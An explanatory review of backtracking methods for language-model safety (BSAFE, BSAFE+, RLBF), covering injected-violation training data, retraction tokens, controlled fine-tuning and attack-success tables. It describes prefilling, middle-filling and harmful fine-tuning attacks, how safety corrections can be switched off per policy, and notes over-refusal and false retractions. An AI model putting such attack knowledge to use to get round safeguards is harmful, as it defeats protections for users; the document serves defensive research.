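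Sel and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, to 1.5 to get more varied examples. A token that is 100 times as probable as another at a temperature of 1 is only about 22 times as probable at 1.5. This also makes unlikely and clumsy wording more common. The paper doesn't describe any check that the marked sentences were harmful, that the corrections were safe, or that the rest of the answer was clean.

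These are injected violations only in a loose sense, because Gemma wrote everything in one pass and no one inserted a bad sentence into a finished safe answer.

The training set also contained ordinary examples, so that the model would not learn to find a mistake in every text. Their questions came from Alpaca and the training portions of GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems), and Gemma 2 27B again wrote the answers.

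### Copying a passage in order to remove it

Each training example starts with a question x, a good opening g and a harmful passage v. The special token BACKTRACK and an exact copy of v come next, followed by the special token REPLACE, the safe replacement s and the rest of the answer c. In the leadership example, the model would write BACKTRACK, repeat "He is smart and confident", write REPLACE followed by "They are smart and confident", and continue with the next point about leaders.

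The loss for one violation is

L = − log p(BACKTRACK, v, REPLACE, s, c | x, g, v),

averaged over the examples. (The formula in the paper seems to leave v out of the context on the right, but the training format includes it.)

The harmful passage appears twice, first only as context and then as what Sel and colleagues describe as a target for the model to reproduce. Their statement that they are "not finetuning the model to generate the harmful parts in the response" is therefore true only of the first copy.

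The second copy probably does little damage. Training on it makes v more probable after the model has already written v and BACKTRACK, which is different from making v more probable after a harmless opening. Copying is also easy for a language model, so after a word or two of the copy, each remaining token is nearly certain and contributes almost nothing to the loss.

Still, the same parameters produce both copies, and the training set contains many harmful passages, so training on the copy could make the model more likely to write such passages in the first place. Zhang and colleagues left the unsafe opening out of their loss to avoid making it more probable. They could do this because RESET deletes everything before it, while BSAFE needs the copy to show which words to remove.

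One could settle the matter by masking the second copy in a comparison model, or by counting how often models write harmful passages unprompted before and after the training. Sel and colleagues report neither, and their safety tests wouldn't reveal the problem, because a model that wrote harmful passages more often but corrected every one would still look safe.

Copying also takes time because the model writes each harmful passage twice before replacing it. The paper claims a minimal effect on efficiency but gives no timings, and its limitations section acknowledges that the overhead of backtracking could matter in some deployments.

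### Adjusting each policy separately

Each safety policy, such as sexism or racism, can have its own BACKTRACK and REPLACE. A provider can make the model stricter about one policy, without changing how it handles the others, by adding a number b to the score of that policy's backtrack token before the program picks the next token. This multiplies the token's odds by eᵇ. If the model gives the token for sexism a probability of 1%, adding 3 raises it to about 17%. Subtracting a large number effectively switches off correction for that policy.

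Sel and colleagues give the example of a medical researcher who wants to examine a model's medical knowledge and would find a rule against medical information a nuisance. The idea resembles the adjustment of the RESET token in 2024, except that RESET had a single setting for every kind of harm. Sel and colleagues didn't test the idea, so it is unclear how cleanly the policies separate. A sentence can be both sexist and racist, and a model with one token switched off might use the other.

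### Results on answers that go wrong midway

For the main test, Sel and colleagues put together 100 cases, each with a question, a helpful opening and the first part of a harmful passage. The model had to continue from there. They also used Harmful HEx-PHI, the set of harmful requests and answers that Qi and colleagues built to study shallow alignment. Gemini 2.0, another Google model, judged the results. A case counted as a failure if the tested model gave any harmful information, even if it then refused to give more.

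| Model | Mid-answer cases, instruction-tuned | Mid-answer cases, BSAFE | Harmful HEx-PHI, instruction-tuned | Harmful HEx-PHI, BSAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 58% | 6% | 63.7% | 5.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52% | 9% | 61.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama 3 1B | 69% | 7% | 77.0% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3 3B | 66% | 7% | 71.3% | 6.0% |

These are failure rates, so lower is safer. Base models without instruction tuning did even worse, failing in 76% to 83% of the mid-answer cases. With only 100 cases, a measured rate of 9% could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 16%. The differences among the BSAFE models could therefore be chance, but the improvement over the instruction-tuned models is far too large to be.

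The mid-answer cases closely resemble the training data because both pair a harmless question with an answer that starts well and then turns harmful. Harmful HEx-PHI is a harder test of generalization because its requests are openly harmful and a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the answers. The BSAFE models did just as well on it. But both tests use prefilling, and the only other kind of attack Sel and colleagues tried was fine-tuning on harmful examples.

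Sel and colleagues also compared BSAFE with resetting on Gemma 2 9B. On the mid-answer cases, the reset model failed 45% of the time and the BSAFE model 9%. The gap more likely reflects what the models had learned to detect than an advantage of editing over starting again, because a reset in the middle of an answer would remove the harmful passage just as thoroughly as an edit. In the paper's illustration of the problem, a reset model never resets and continues a hateful passage about a religious group. That failure would be unsurprising if its training had covered only bad openings to harmful requests. They don't say what data they used for the reset model, and a fair comparison would train both models on the same 128,000 pairs.

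The main advantage of editing is that it keeps the good part of the answer, but this test doesn't measure that. The judge decided only whether the answer contained harm, so an answer that BSAFE repaired and one that a reset replaced with a refusal would both count as safe.

The test also does not show how BSAFE handles on-policy errors, the chance mistakes that motivated the method. The researchers supplied the start of every violation, and the models always picked the most probable next token, which removes the randomness that produces these errors.

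### What happened to ordinary answers

Sel and colleagues used the GSM8K and MATH test questions to check whether the training had made the models less capable. Gemma 2 9B went from 66.4% to 66.6% on GSM8K and stayed at 35.4% on MATH. Llama 3 8B went from 63.1% to 63.4% on GSM8K and from 49.8% to 49.3% on MATH.

These scores are reassuring about mathematics, but the training mix included examples from the same two collections, which would have helped keep the scores up. Mathematics problems also give a model few chances to write a stereotype or flag a possible one. Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, later found that data made this way lowered the quality of general answers.

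The 2025 experiments also don't measure how often the models correct harmless text. This is a serious gap because the violations can be as mild as "He is smart and confident". That sentence is a poor description of leaders in general but a fine one of a particular man, so a model that has learned to react to the wording could start "correcting" ordinary biographies. With DeRTa, which taught models to say "sorry" at every position, over-refusal had increased badly while results on standard tests barely changed.

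### Using the backtrack tokens to protect later training

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. A few harmful examples can undo the model's safety training, mostly by changing how its answers begin. Qi and colleagues had therefore proposed constrained fine-tuning, which limits changes to the first five tokens. It multiplies the usual training signal for token yₜ by

wₜ = 2σ( βₜ · [log p₀(yₜ) − log p(yₜ)] ),

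where p₀ is the original model's probability for the token and p is the current one. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more probable than it was. Suppose training has made a token ten times as probable. With βₜ = 2, which Qi and colleagues used for the second to fifth tokens, the weight falls to about 0.02. With βₜ = 0.1, which they used after the fifth, it is still about 0.89. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 88.9% of test requests with the standard loss and 4.6% with the constraint.

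This protects only the opening, so prefilling can still get around it. Sel and colleagues wanted protection wherever an answer turns harmful, and a BSAFE model already has a signal for that in the probability of its backtrack tokens. They called their method controlled fine-tuning. It keeps a frozen copy of the BSAFE model and runs it over the customer's training text. Write qₜ(b) for the probability that the frozen model gives to backtrack token b at position t, and pₜ for the probabilities of the model in training. At each position, training maximizes

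αₜ · Σ_b qₜ(b) · log pₜ(b) + (1 − αₜ) · log pₜ(yₜ).

In the experiment, αₜ was 1 if the frozen model's backtrack tokens had a total probability above 1%, and 0 otherwise. The new model learns the customer's token as usual when αₜ is 0, but learns to backtrack instead when αₜ is 1.

Sel and colleagues describe this as keeping the new model close to the old one, but the formula also pushes the new model to backtrack more often. The sum includes only backtrack tokens, so it is highest when the new model gives them all of the probability. If the frozen model would backtrack 2% of the time at some point, training pushes the new model towards backtracking there every time, although the push is weak when the original probability is low. This improves safety under attack but could make false corrections more common.

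They fine-tuned the Gemma 2 9B BSAFE model on 100 harmful examples, going through them 25 times, and tested it with and without prefilling.

| Fine-tuning method | Mid-answer cases, no prefilling | Mid-answer cases, prefilling | Harmful HEx-PHI, no prefilling | Harmful HEx-PHI, prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained (first tokens) | 0% | 28% | 5.3% | 80.3% |
| Controlled (backtrack tokens) | 0% | 12% | 3.3% | 7.7% |

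Before this fine-tuning, the model failed under prefilling in 9% of the mid-answer cases and 5.7% of the Harmful HEx-PHI cases. Controlled fine-tuning preserved nearly all of its protection against prefilling. The constrained method kept direct requests safe but lost most of that protection on Harmful HEx-PHI, as one would expect if the method protects only the opening of an answer.

Sel and colleagues didn't test whether customers could still fine-tune the model for harmless tasks. All the training examples were harmful, so a method that prevented the model from learning anything would have scored very well. Qi and colleagues had also tested their constraint on harmless tasks such as summarizing conversations. The defence also works only if the company runs the training, since anyone with a private copy of the weights can use the ordinary loss.

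Other researchers have since found different ways to choose which tokens to protect. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) applies a guard model to partial answers and adjusts the loss token by token. In *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare the losses of an unsafe model and a useful one to identify and remove risky tokens. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) identifies safety-critical tokens by comparing an aligned model with its base model, and allows the least change to those tokens. In its tests on three ordinary tasks, with up to 10% harmful examples in the data, accuracy was comparable to that of unrestricted fine-tuning, while attacks succeeded in 5.75% to 9.27% of cases on one safety benchmark and 13.5% to 29.5% on another. Protecting selected tokens can therefore leave a model free to learn its new task,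 at least when the tokens are chosen by comparing the aligned and base models.

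## Late 2025: injecting violations into answers that were safe

BSAFE, the method of *Backtracking for Safety* (2025), had the model copy a harmful passage before replacing it. To make the training data, a single model had invented each question, answer, violation and correction in one pass. By the end of the year, its makers had decided that the copying was wasteful and the answers weren't very good. Sel and colleagues changed both in a NeurIPS 2025 paper and called the new training data BSAFE+.

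A BSAFE+ example begins as a complete, harmless answer to somebody's question. A language model inserts the unsafe passage only afterwards, so these are injected violations in the full sense. The recipe has four steps:

1. The model that is to be trained answers a chat query.
2. A program cuts the answer in two at a random point.
3. A language model continues the first part with a subtle violation, marks where the harm begins and names its category.
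4. The program builds a label from the category, a command to delete the last X tokens, and the original second part of the answer.

The paper is mostly about a reinforcement learning stage that comes after this training, but the data can be used without it.

### The answer and the cut

The queries come from sources such as datasets of conversations between people and models. BSAFE had instead used a model to generate questions people might ask.

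Sel and colleagues describe the model that writes the answers both as "a capable base model to be trained" and as an instruction-tuned model. They presumably use "base model" to mean the model that safety training starts from, which can already answer questions. A base model in the usual sense would be a poor choice for writing the answers.

Violations in BSAFE+ are meant to appear at random places in the answers and still fit their surroundings. A ready-made offensive sentence inserted at random would rarely fit, so a model writes each violation for the place where it will appear. The model receives the question and the first part of the answer, and has to continue from exactly where that part stops, even in the middle of a sentence.

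It doesn't receive the second part of the original answer, so the inserted text follows smoothly from what comes before it but may not lead into that second part. This does no harm, because the second part returns only after the model has retracted the insertion.

### What the injection prompt asks for

The prompt requires a continuation that reads like part of the same answer, without stock phrases that would signal a change of tone or show that the text is machine-written. The harm should come soon, probably within the next sentence, but the writer may first add a few harmless linking words, separated from the harmful part by a marker. If the query is about mathematics or programming, the writer should decline, because a harmful continuation would make no sense.

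These rules ban the most obvious phrases because, if every injected violation in the training data began with the same phrase, the model could learn to detect the phrase and ignore the content. It would then do well on test cases made with the same prompt but miss violations without the phrase. The ban makes this shortcut less useful, though a model may still find patterns that a person wouldn't notice.

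The prompt also requires violations to be clear but as nuanced as possible, so that they don't seem extreme. These requirements are hard to combine, and the prompt's two worked examples lean heavily towards nuance. In one, categorized under health, someone asks about a new vaccine. The continuation praises the vaccine, then mentions doubts about its safety and some people's belief that it could cause lasting health problems.

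That sentence is true of almost any vaccine as a report of what some people believe. It is misleading because it doesn't say whether the doubts have any basis. A model trained on many such cases might learn to avoid insinuation, which would be useful, or it might learn to retract any mention of public doubts about a medicine. Which it learns depends on whether the ordinary training data contain enough legitimate sentences of the same kind.

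The category names raise a similar problem. The prompt lists 18 of them without definitions. Some, such as hate speech and harassment, name a kind of harm, while others, including politics, finance, legal, and religion and belief, name only a subject. A sentence about a tax rule could come under finance or legal whether or not anything is wrong with it, so the model can learn what a passage is about from its label more reliably than why it was unsafe.

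The writer may also choose several categories for one passage. The second worked example, about leadership, has both the toxic text and hate speech tags on a passage whose only fault is that it calls a good leader "he". The published training format, however, allows one category token per violation.

### A command with a number in it

After a violation, the trained model should write two special tokens and then the rest of the answer. The first token gives the violation's category, and the second gives the number of preceding tokens to remove.

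This is much shorter than BSAFE's format. For a 10-token violation, a BSAFE model generates the violation, a backtrack token, the violation again and a replace token, for a total of 22 tokens before the safe text begins. A BSAFE+ model generates the violation and the command, which is always two tokens long, for a total of 12. For a 100-token violation, the totals are 202 and 102.

BSAFE+ also removes the second copy of the harmful passage from the training target. This avoids the risk that training on the copy makes the model more likely to produce such passages.

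As in BSAFE, a provider can adjust each category separately, but the loosely defined categories limit how precise the adjustments can be. If the same kind of sexist remark is labeled sometimes as toxic text and sometimes as hate speech in the training data, a provider who wants to be stricter about sexism has to adjust both tokens, which also affects other content in those categories.

The shorter format requires the model to count instead of copying. A small counting error can leave a stray word behind or remove a good one. Sel and colleagues hypothesize that the shorter command may be easier to learn.

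The command can also only remove text from the end. If the model issues it two sentences after a violation, those two sentences are deleted too, even if they were fine. The training examples don't include this case, since the command always comes directly after the inserted passage. They don't seem to include the opposite case either, in which the model stops three words into a violation. A developer could easily add early stops by cutting the inserted passage short at several points and adjusting the number each time. Similarly, DeRTa trained models in 2024 to predict "sorry" at every position of a harmful answer.

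### Hiding text from the user but not from the model

The model only writes the backtrack command. The output handler, a separate program between the model and the user, carries it out by removing the last X tokens from the text the user sees, then shows whatever the model writes next.

A chat service usually sends text to the user while the model is still writing, so a violation could be on the screen before the command arrives. Sel and colleagues have the handler hold back a small buffer of recent tokens. If the model writes 60 tokens per second and the buffer holds 30, the text reaches the user half a second late. A violation that fits in the buffer never appears. If the violation is longer than the buffer, the user sees the beginning of it before it disappears. This may be tolerable on a screen but wouldn't work for a voice assistant, which would already have spoken the words.

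The paper describes the tokens to be removed as the last X before the backtrack token, but the category token sits between the violation and the backtrack token. If the handler counted the category token as one of the X, it would leave the first token of the violation in the answer. Presumably the handler skips the category token, and anyone building such a system would need to make sure that it does.

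As with RESET in 2024, the removed text stays in the model's context. Developers could instead have restored the model to its state at the recovery point by using a program to discard the violation's entries from the KV cache, which stores calculations for the tokens the model has already processed.

Restoring the earlier state can make the model repeat its mistake. If the software always picks the most probable next token, the model would write the same violation from the same state and retract it again, endlessly. With random sampling it would usually escape, but the chance of the same mistake would be as high as it was the first time. If the violation and the command stay in the context, training can teach the model to write something different after them.

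The disadvantage is that the harmful text can still influence what follows, because the passage the user was never supposed to see is the most recent one in the context. The model has to learn to ignore it and continue a sentence that broke off some distance back. The training target includes the rest of the original answer as well as the command, because a model trained only to write the retraction command would get no practice in resuming the answer.

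### How far back to go

The leadership example from the injection prompt shows what the number should be. (A real system counts tokens, but words are easier to follow.) The question is how a good leader operates, and the first part of the answer is

"A good leader operates with integrity, transparency,"

where the cut falls after the comma. The inserted text, shortened a little, is

"and empathy. Typically, he is someone who can inspire others".

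The first three words finish the sentence and start a new one, and they are harmless. The harm marker comes before "he", the first of the seven words that contain the stereotype.

The prompt doesn't show the rest of the original answer, so suppose it was "and accountability. They listen to their teams." The trained model should write this text after the command. The table shows what the reader would see for different values of X.

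| Words removed | Text the reader sees |
|---|---|
| 7 | … with integrity, transparency, and empathy. Typically, and accountability. They listen to their teams. |
| 9 | … with integrity, transparency, and and accountability. They listen to their teams. |
| 10 | … with integrity, transparency, and accountability. They listen to their teams. |
| 11 | … with integrity, and accountability. They listen to their teams. |

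Removing only the seven harmful words leaves a broken sentence, because the three linking words before them were also inserted and the rest of the original answer doesn't fit after them. Removing the linking words too restores the original exactly. The recovery point is therefore where the program cut the answer, three words before the first harmful word.

The published description is less definite. In it, X depends on the length of the violating segment and on "any immediately preceding context identified as part of the violation". The linking words precede the harm, but the injection prompt requires them to be harmless, so they may not count as part of the violation. Elsewhere, Sel and colleagues describe returning to a safe state just before the violation, which could mean before or after the linking words. They also allow slight changes to the second part to make it read fluently after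 the retraction, so one could keep "and empathy. Typically," in the answer and rewrite the continuation to begin "they listen to their teams".

That would produce a good sentence, but it would make the recipe less attractive, because a person or model would have to write a new transition for each example and check that it worked. Going back to the cut needs no judgement, since the program that made the cut already has its position.

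It also means that the number doesn't depend on exactly where the harm marker is. In the vaccine example, the marker has 16 harmless words before it and 14 words after it. A program that returns to the cut removes all 30 and gets the right result even if the marker is misplaced by a few words. If the program relied on the marker instead, it would leave more than half of the insertion in the answer.

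The full version of the leadership example shows that the marked passage can also be too long. After "others" it continues with a clause about a positive work environment and then a sentence saying that good leaders are hardworking and diligent. All of this is inside the harm markers, 20 words in total, though the stereotype ends well before that. The number is still right if it covers the whole insertion, which is now 23 words. But the command comes a full sentence after the problem, so the example trains the model on a late retraction, and the handler needs a larger buffer to keep the passage off the screen.

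### The violation is missing from the formula

Someone who wanted to reproduce BSAFE+ from the paper would run into a problem with the training loss. Write x for the question, g for the good first part of the answer, v for the inserted text and r for the rest of the original answer. Sel and colleagues define the input as x followed by g. The target is the category token, the backtrack command and r. In the notation used for the earlier methods, the loss for one example is

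L = − log p(CATEGORY, BACKTRACK X, r | x, g).

The inserted text v appears in neither the input nor the target, so the formula, taken literally, trains the model to report a violation after a safe opening and delete the last X tokens.

This makes no sense in the leadership example, where the command is to remove ten words but the opening has only seven. The handler would delete the entire answer so far. The model also couldn't predict the number or the category, because both depend on a passage it can't see.

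Training on such examples would teach the model to retract good text, at least when the software samples tokens at random. Suppose the training mix contained one ordinary answer of 200 tokens, in which the model should carry on at every position, for each injected example. The mix would then contain about one retraction for every 200 positions without one, and the model would learn to retract good text about 0.5% of the time at each position. Over a new answer of 200 tokens, the chance of at least one groundless retraction would be about 63%.

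The likely intention is to include the violation in the context:

L = − log p(CATEGORY, BACKTRACK X, r | x, g, v).

This masks v, as in the recovery examples of 2024. The target then comes after the violation, as it does when the model is in use.

Several things in the paper support this reading. According to the paper, the model should write the command once a violation has occurred, and the violation ends at the token before the command. The second step of the published procedure builds a complete answer containing the violation, which would be strange if v were used only to measure its length. The formula for BSAFE had the same gap, although its training format clearly included the harmful passage, so the omission may be a habit of notation. The trained models also recovered from most answers that had already turned harmful, which they would have been unlikely to do if they had seen the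 command only after clean text.

Other passages fit the literal reading better. Sel and colleagues say that the loss trains the model "to recognize the context leading to a violation", which could describe a model that detects a violation before it starts. They also call the data "masked" and explain that the command and the safe continuation effectively replace the violation. Masking normally leaves the text in place and only removes it from the loss. They use the same input, without v, when they reuse the loss in the reinforcement learning stage, so the omission appears more than once.

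The program cuts a harmless answer at a random point, so nothing in the opening leads to the violation. Any lead-in is in the linking words, which are part of the inserted text. The data therefore don't fit the idea of a model that anticipates a violation before the inserted text begins.

The paper's wording is ambiguous on this point. The code would resolve the ambiguity, but according to the paper's checklist, Sel and colleagues hadn't released it and would consider doing so after acceptance. A developer who follows the recipe should put the violation in the context and mask it, since the other version has no plausible way of working. The ambiguity matters more for interpreting the results, because it is hard to know exactly which training procedure produced them.

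On either reading, the loss never rewards the model for writing v.

### What the original answer provides

Starting from a safe answer solves a labelling problem. To make recovery data from an answer that is already harmful, someone has to decide where the harm begins, how much of the earlier text led up to it, and what the answer should have said instead. People disagree about these judgments, especially when the violations are subtle. With BSAFE+, the recovery point is known because the program cut the answer there, and a safe continuation is available because the model wrote it before the violation was injected.

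This recipe assumes that the original answer was safe. If its second part already contained a stereotype, the training example would teach the model to retract the inserted violation and then write the stereotype. Sel and colleagues mention using a safety critic, a model that reads answers and marks unsafe passages, to analyse the SFT data, but they don't list checking the original answers as a step in the recipe.

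The continuation is also in the model's own style, so training on it changes the model less. Suppose the model typically gives a probability of 0.8 to the tokens of its own answers and 0.4 to those of another model's answers. A continuation of 100 tokens then adds about 22 to the loss if it comes from the model itself and about 92 if it comes from the other model. Training on the other model's text also pushes three times as hard on each token, mostly towards features unrelated to safety, such as that model's vocabulary, sentence length and way of explaining things.

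When the target is made from the model's own text, the surprising parts are the two special tokens and the first words of the resumed sentence, so those are the parts the model can learn from. BSAFE+ uses the model's own answers within the safety examples, while Qi and colleagues had used them only for the harmless part of their data.

The advantage depends on each model writing its own answers. Sel and colleagues trained several sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3, and text typical of one model is not typical of another. A developer who wants the full benefit has to generate a new dataset for each model. Sharing one dataset would take less work but would bring back part of the problem of training a model on text unlike its own.

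A small model's answers may also be mediocre, and training on them won't improve the model. The training is meant only to add the ability to retract, leaving everything else unchanged.

BSAFE+ gives the model realistic text to return to, but the violations are written for it and are not in its own style. They come from a prompt that asks for subtle harm, and the trained model's actual mistakes may look quite different. They may be clumsier, or come from a misunderstanding of the question that has built up over several sentences.

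### Did the answers get better?

The original BSAFE experiments had shown no loss of mathematical ability. To test how the training affected ordinary conversation, Sel and colleagues compared models on LMSYS, a collection of real chat queries. Gemini 2.0 judged which of two models gave the better answer.

| Training data | Wins for the trained model | Wins for the standard instruction-tuned model |
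|---|---|---|
| BSAFE | 28.2% | 71.8% |
| BSAFE+ | 49.4% | 50.6% |

The standard model beat the BSAFE model about five times out of seven. Against the BSAFE+ model it came out almost exactly even.

The first result is a large loss of quality. Benchmarks in mathematics had not detected it because a dull or badly organised explanation can still reach the right answer, whereas a judge of chat answers notices whether the answer is specific and well written.

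Sel and colleagues attribute the loss to generic questions and weaker answers in the BSAFE data. The ability of the model that wrote them, Gemma 2 27B, probably wasn't the cause, since it is larger than any of the models they trained. But it had to do everything in a single response at a high temperature, which could easily have made its answers worse.

The comparison doesn't show which of the changes in BSAFE+ made the difference. BSAFE+ uses real queries instead of invented ones, and the trained model's own answers instead of another model's. It is also more than twice as large and uses a different command. To separate these causes, one could keep the queries fixed and change only which model writes the answers, or keep the answers fixed and change only the command. The test may also favour BSAFE+ somewhat, because both LMSYS and the BSAFE+ training questions consist of chat queries.

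The figures have no error bars because, according to the paper's checklist, training several versions of every model would have taken too much computing power. With 1,000 comparisons, chance alone could move a result near 50% by about 3 percentage points in either direction, and with 200 by about 7. This much variation could hide a small loss of quality from BSAFE+, but it is too small to explain the loss from BSAFE.

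The result could also be even if the models raised many false alarms. If a model retracts a harmless sentence and then writes an equally good one, a judge who reads the finished text sees nothing wrong, and the user loses only a little time. A false alarm shows up in this kind of test when the new text is worse, for instance because it is vaguer or omits a true but sensitive point. One would have to count the commands to find out how often the models retract harmless text.

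### Size, cost and the rest of the mix

Sel and colleagues made 300,000 examples, compared with 128,000 for BSAFE. They report that fine-tuning took 250 GPU hours, which is three seconds of GPU time per example, or about 31 hours on a machine with eight GPUs. The 250 hours cover SFT but not the writing of 300,000 answers and as many violations. A developer who makes a separate dataset for every model has to repeat that writing each time.

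This is a modest expense for a company that trains its own models. No human has to write or label anything, and an existing collection of chat queries is enough to start. Because the cost is low, it is also practical to rebuild the data when the safety policy changes, by editing the list of categories in the injection prompt and rerunning the prompt on the same answers.

The training data included ordinary instruction-following examples to preserve the model's general abilities. As in BSAFE, these examples also keep the model from learning that every answer contains a mistake.

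They also have to cover mathematics and programming, where the injection prompt produces no violations. That is reasonable for most programming questions, but code contains comments, names and sample data, and a model can write something offensive in any of them. Sel and colleagues' first example in arguing for backtracking is an offensive comment in pages of correct code. If the prompt works as instructed, the BSAFE+ data contain no such examples, and the model has to transfer the skill from ordinary prose.

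## What the injected data achieved, and what reinforcement learning added

Sel and colleagues tested the BSAFE+ data on five small models: Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and Llama 3 with 1, 3 and 8 billion. They compared four versions of each model:

- the standard instruction-tuned model
- the same model after ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded safe answers but gave the model no way to retract anything
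- the model after SFT on the BSAFE+ data
- the model after a further stage of reinforcement learning in which it could use the backtrack command, which they call RLBF, for reinforcement learning with backtracking feedback

In the tests with suffix and decoding attacks, they also compared their models with circuit breakers, a defence that Zou and colleagues proposed in 2024. This method trains a model's internal activations directly, pushing them away from their original values on harmful text and keeping them unchanged on harmless text. The model then can't continue harmful text coherently, so it can break off in the middle of a harmful answer, but it hasn't learned to return to a good one.

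### Safer under attack than without one

Both main tests use chat queries from LMSYS. In the middle-filling test, the model has to continue an answer that has just turned unsafe, similar to the mid-answer cases in the BSAFE experiments. The other test gives the model a harmful query and no part of the answer. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Model | Middle filling: instruction-tuned | Middle filling: BSAFE+ | Middle filling: RLBF | Plain queries: instruction-tuned | Plain queries: BSAFE+ | Plain queries: RLBF |
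|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 71 | 4 | 5 | 25 | 14 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 75 | 3 | 3 | 28 | 15 | 2 |
| Llama 3 1B | 68 | 6 | 7 | 24 | 14 | 1 |
| Llama 3 3B | 77 | 5 | 5 | 28 | 17 | 2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 81 | 5 | 3 | 27 | 16 | 1 |

Averaged over the five models, SFT on the injected data reduced the failure rate under middle filling from 74.4% to 4.6%. On plain harmful queries it only went from 26.4% to 15.2%. Someone who wanted harmful text from a BSAFE+ model would have done better to ask for it than to write the beginning of it, which is the opposite of what one expects from an attack. (The comparison is loose, because the two tests don't use the same queries.)

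Middle filling closely resembles the training data. In both, a chat query is followed by an answer that begins well but then contains a violation that the model didn't write. The kinds of violation also match, since Sel and colleagues break down the results using category names from the injection prompt. They report that three of the RLBF models stopped between 92% and 98% of attacks in each of ten categories, with the lowest rates for sexually explicit content and illicit drugs. These rates are all multiples of 2%, as they would be with 50 cases per category, so the best and worst categories may differ by only three cases.

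On the plain queries, the model has to catch a violation it has just written. This may be harder because the model gave its own words a high probability, while it tends to give a planted passage a low one. If the model gives an average probability of 0.6 to its own tokens and 0.2 to planted ones, ten of its own tokens have a joint probability of about 0.006, and ten planted tokens about 0.0000001. A model that learned to retract whenever the text suddenly became improbable would do very well on planted violations but miss its own. Whether the BSAFE+ models rely on this cue is unknown, but the training data would reinforce its use.

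Another possible explanation is that the models had less training on openly harmful requests like the plain queries, since most training violations interrupt an answer to an ordinary question. The early 2025 results count against this, because BSAFE models rarely failed on Harmful HEx-PHI, which combines openly harmful requests with another model's words. They seem to have handled harmful requests as long as the harmful words weren't their own, although their training data differed from BSAFE+.

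### Practising on someone else's mistakes

The problem is older than language models. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, studied programs that learn by copying an expert, for instance to steer a car in a racing game. An expert who stays on the road never demonstrates how to get back onto it. Suppose the learner errs with probability ε per step in the situations an expert would be in. Its extra cost over T steps can then be as high as

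T²ε,

because a single error can take it somewhere unfamiliar, where it may go wrong at every remaining step. If the learner instead has the error rate ε in the situations that its own behaviour leads to, the extra cost is at most

u·T·ε,

where u is the most that one wrong step can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With ε = 0.001, T = 100 and u = 1, the first bound is 10 and the second is 0.1.

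Ross and colleagues got the better bound with a method they called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner chooses the actions, and the expert gives the action it would have taken at each point. These corrections go into the dataset, and the learner trains again on everything collected so far.

Injected violations are only a partial solution. They show the model what to do after a violation, but someone else chooses where the violation occurs. The backtrack command helps in a different way, by keeping u small, because one command undoes a violation that the model would otherwise be stuck with.

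Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, found the same mismatch in mathematics and programming. In their set-up, a model answers a problem, is told to look for a possible error, and answers again. They first tried SFT on pairs of wrong and right answers that the model had produced before training. As training went on, the model got better at correcting first attempts from its original version but worse at correcting its new ones, apparently because training had changed the errors it made.

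They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on attempts it generated as it trained, a method they call SCoRe. For programming, they used Gemini 1.0 Pro and had it repair both its own faulty programs and those written by PaLM 2, an older Google model.

| Training | PaLM 2's programs repaired | Own programs, first attempt correct | Own programs, second attempt correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3% | 53.7% | 56.7% |
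| SFT on correction pairs | 59.8% | 56.1% | 54.3% |
| SCoRe | 60.6% | 52.4% | 64.6% |

SFT did almost as well as reinforcement learning at correcting PaLM 2's mistakes. When the model revised its own programs, SFT made the second attempt slightly worse than the first, while SCoRe, the reinforcement learning method, made it 12.2 points better. The safety results are very similar, with BSAFE+ and RLBF tying on planted violations but differing widely on the model's own.

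Later work mostly agrees, with one partial exception. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed identical errors either in a user's message or in the model's own answer. Averaged over 14 models, the success rate was 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's answer. At that rate, a model that reached the right result for 60% of the errors in user messages would do so for about 21% of the errors in its own answers. This may partly explain why instruction-tuned models do so badly under middle filling. They may well detect a stereotype when a user writes it, yet continue it when it appears in their own answer.

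Tsui then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 reasoning examples, many of which contained corrections, and the gap shrank by 76.0%. Other models had written the examples, and over 98% of the examples weren't about mathematics, but the test problems were mostly mathematical. A model can therefore learn to make corrections from other models' examples and apply this to new kinds of error.

But Tsui measured this improvement on planted errors too. When models without this training were shown errors they had really made and failed to correct, presented as the user's, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. These errors are harder to catch because they were selected from ones the model had already missed, and many probably came from a lack of knowledge. Lack of knowledge is a less likely reason for missing a violation, since a model that writes an insult can usually tell that it is one.

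Two papers from 2026 argue for on-policy training in safety more generally. Both use distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's predictions token by token. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), the teacher has a safety instruction in its prompt. Ordinary SFT left a substantial KL divergence between the student and this teacher, even though the training answers came from the model itself. This matters for BSAFE+, whose safe continuations also come from the model being trained. Training on text in the model's own style may not be enough if the model, when generating alone, has to continue from text unlike what it continued in training.

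*Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) used a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher that had learned about safety from its pretraining data. Students that learned from text the teacher had written could end up less robust than a model with standard safety training, so the method instead has the student write while the teacher corrects its predictions. Neither paper involves retracting text, so they support the general argument more than they support this explanation of the BSAFE+ results.

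A model can also be trained on its own errors without reinforcement learning. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025), a student model begins a task, an expert model takes over at a random turn, and the student then trains on what the expert did. The equivalent for safety would be to let the model answer harmful queries, keep the answers that go wrong, and attach a backtrack command and a safe continuation to each. Someone would have to find where the harm begins in each answer, a step BSAFE+ avoids, but a second model could do this. Sel and colleagues report no such experiment, so their results don't show whether the models needed reinforcement learning or only better examples.

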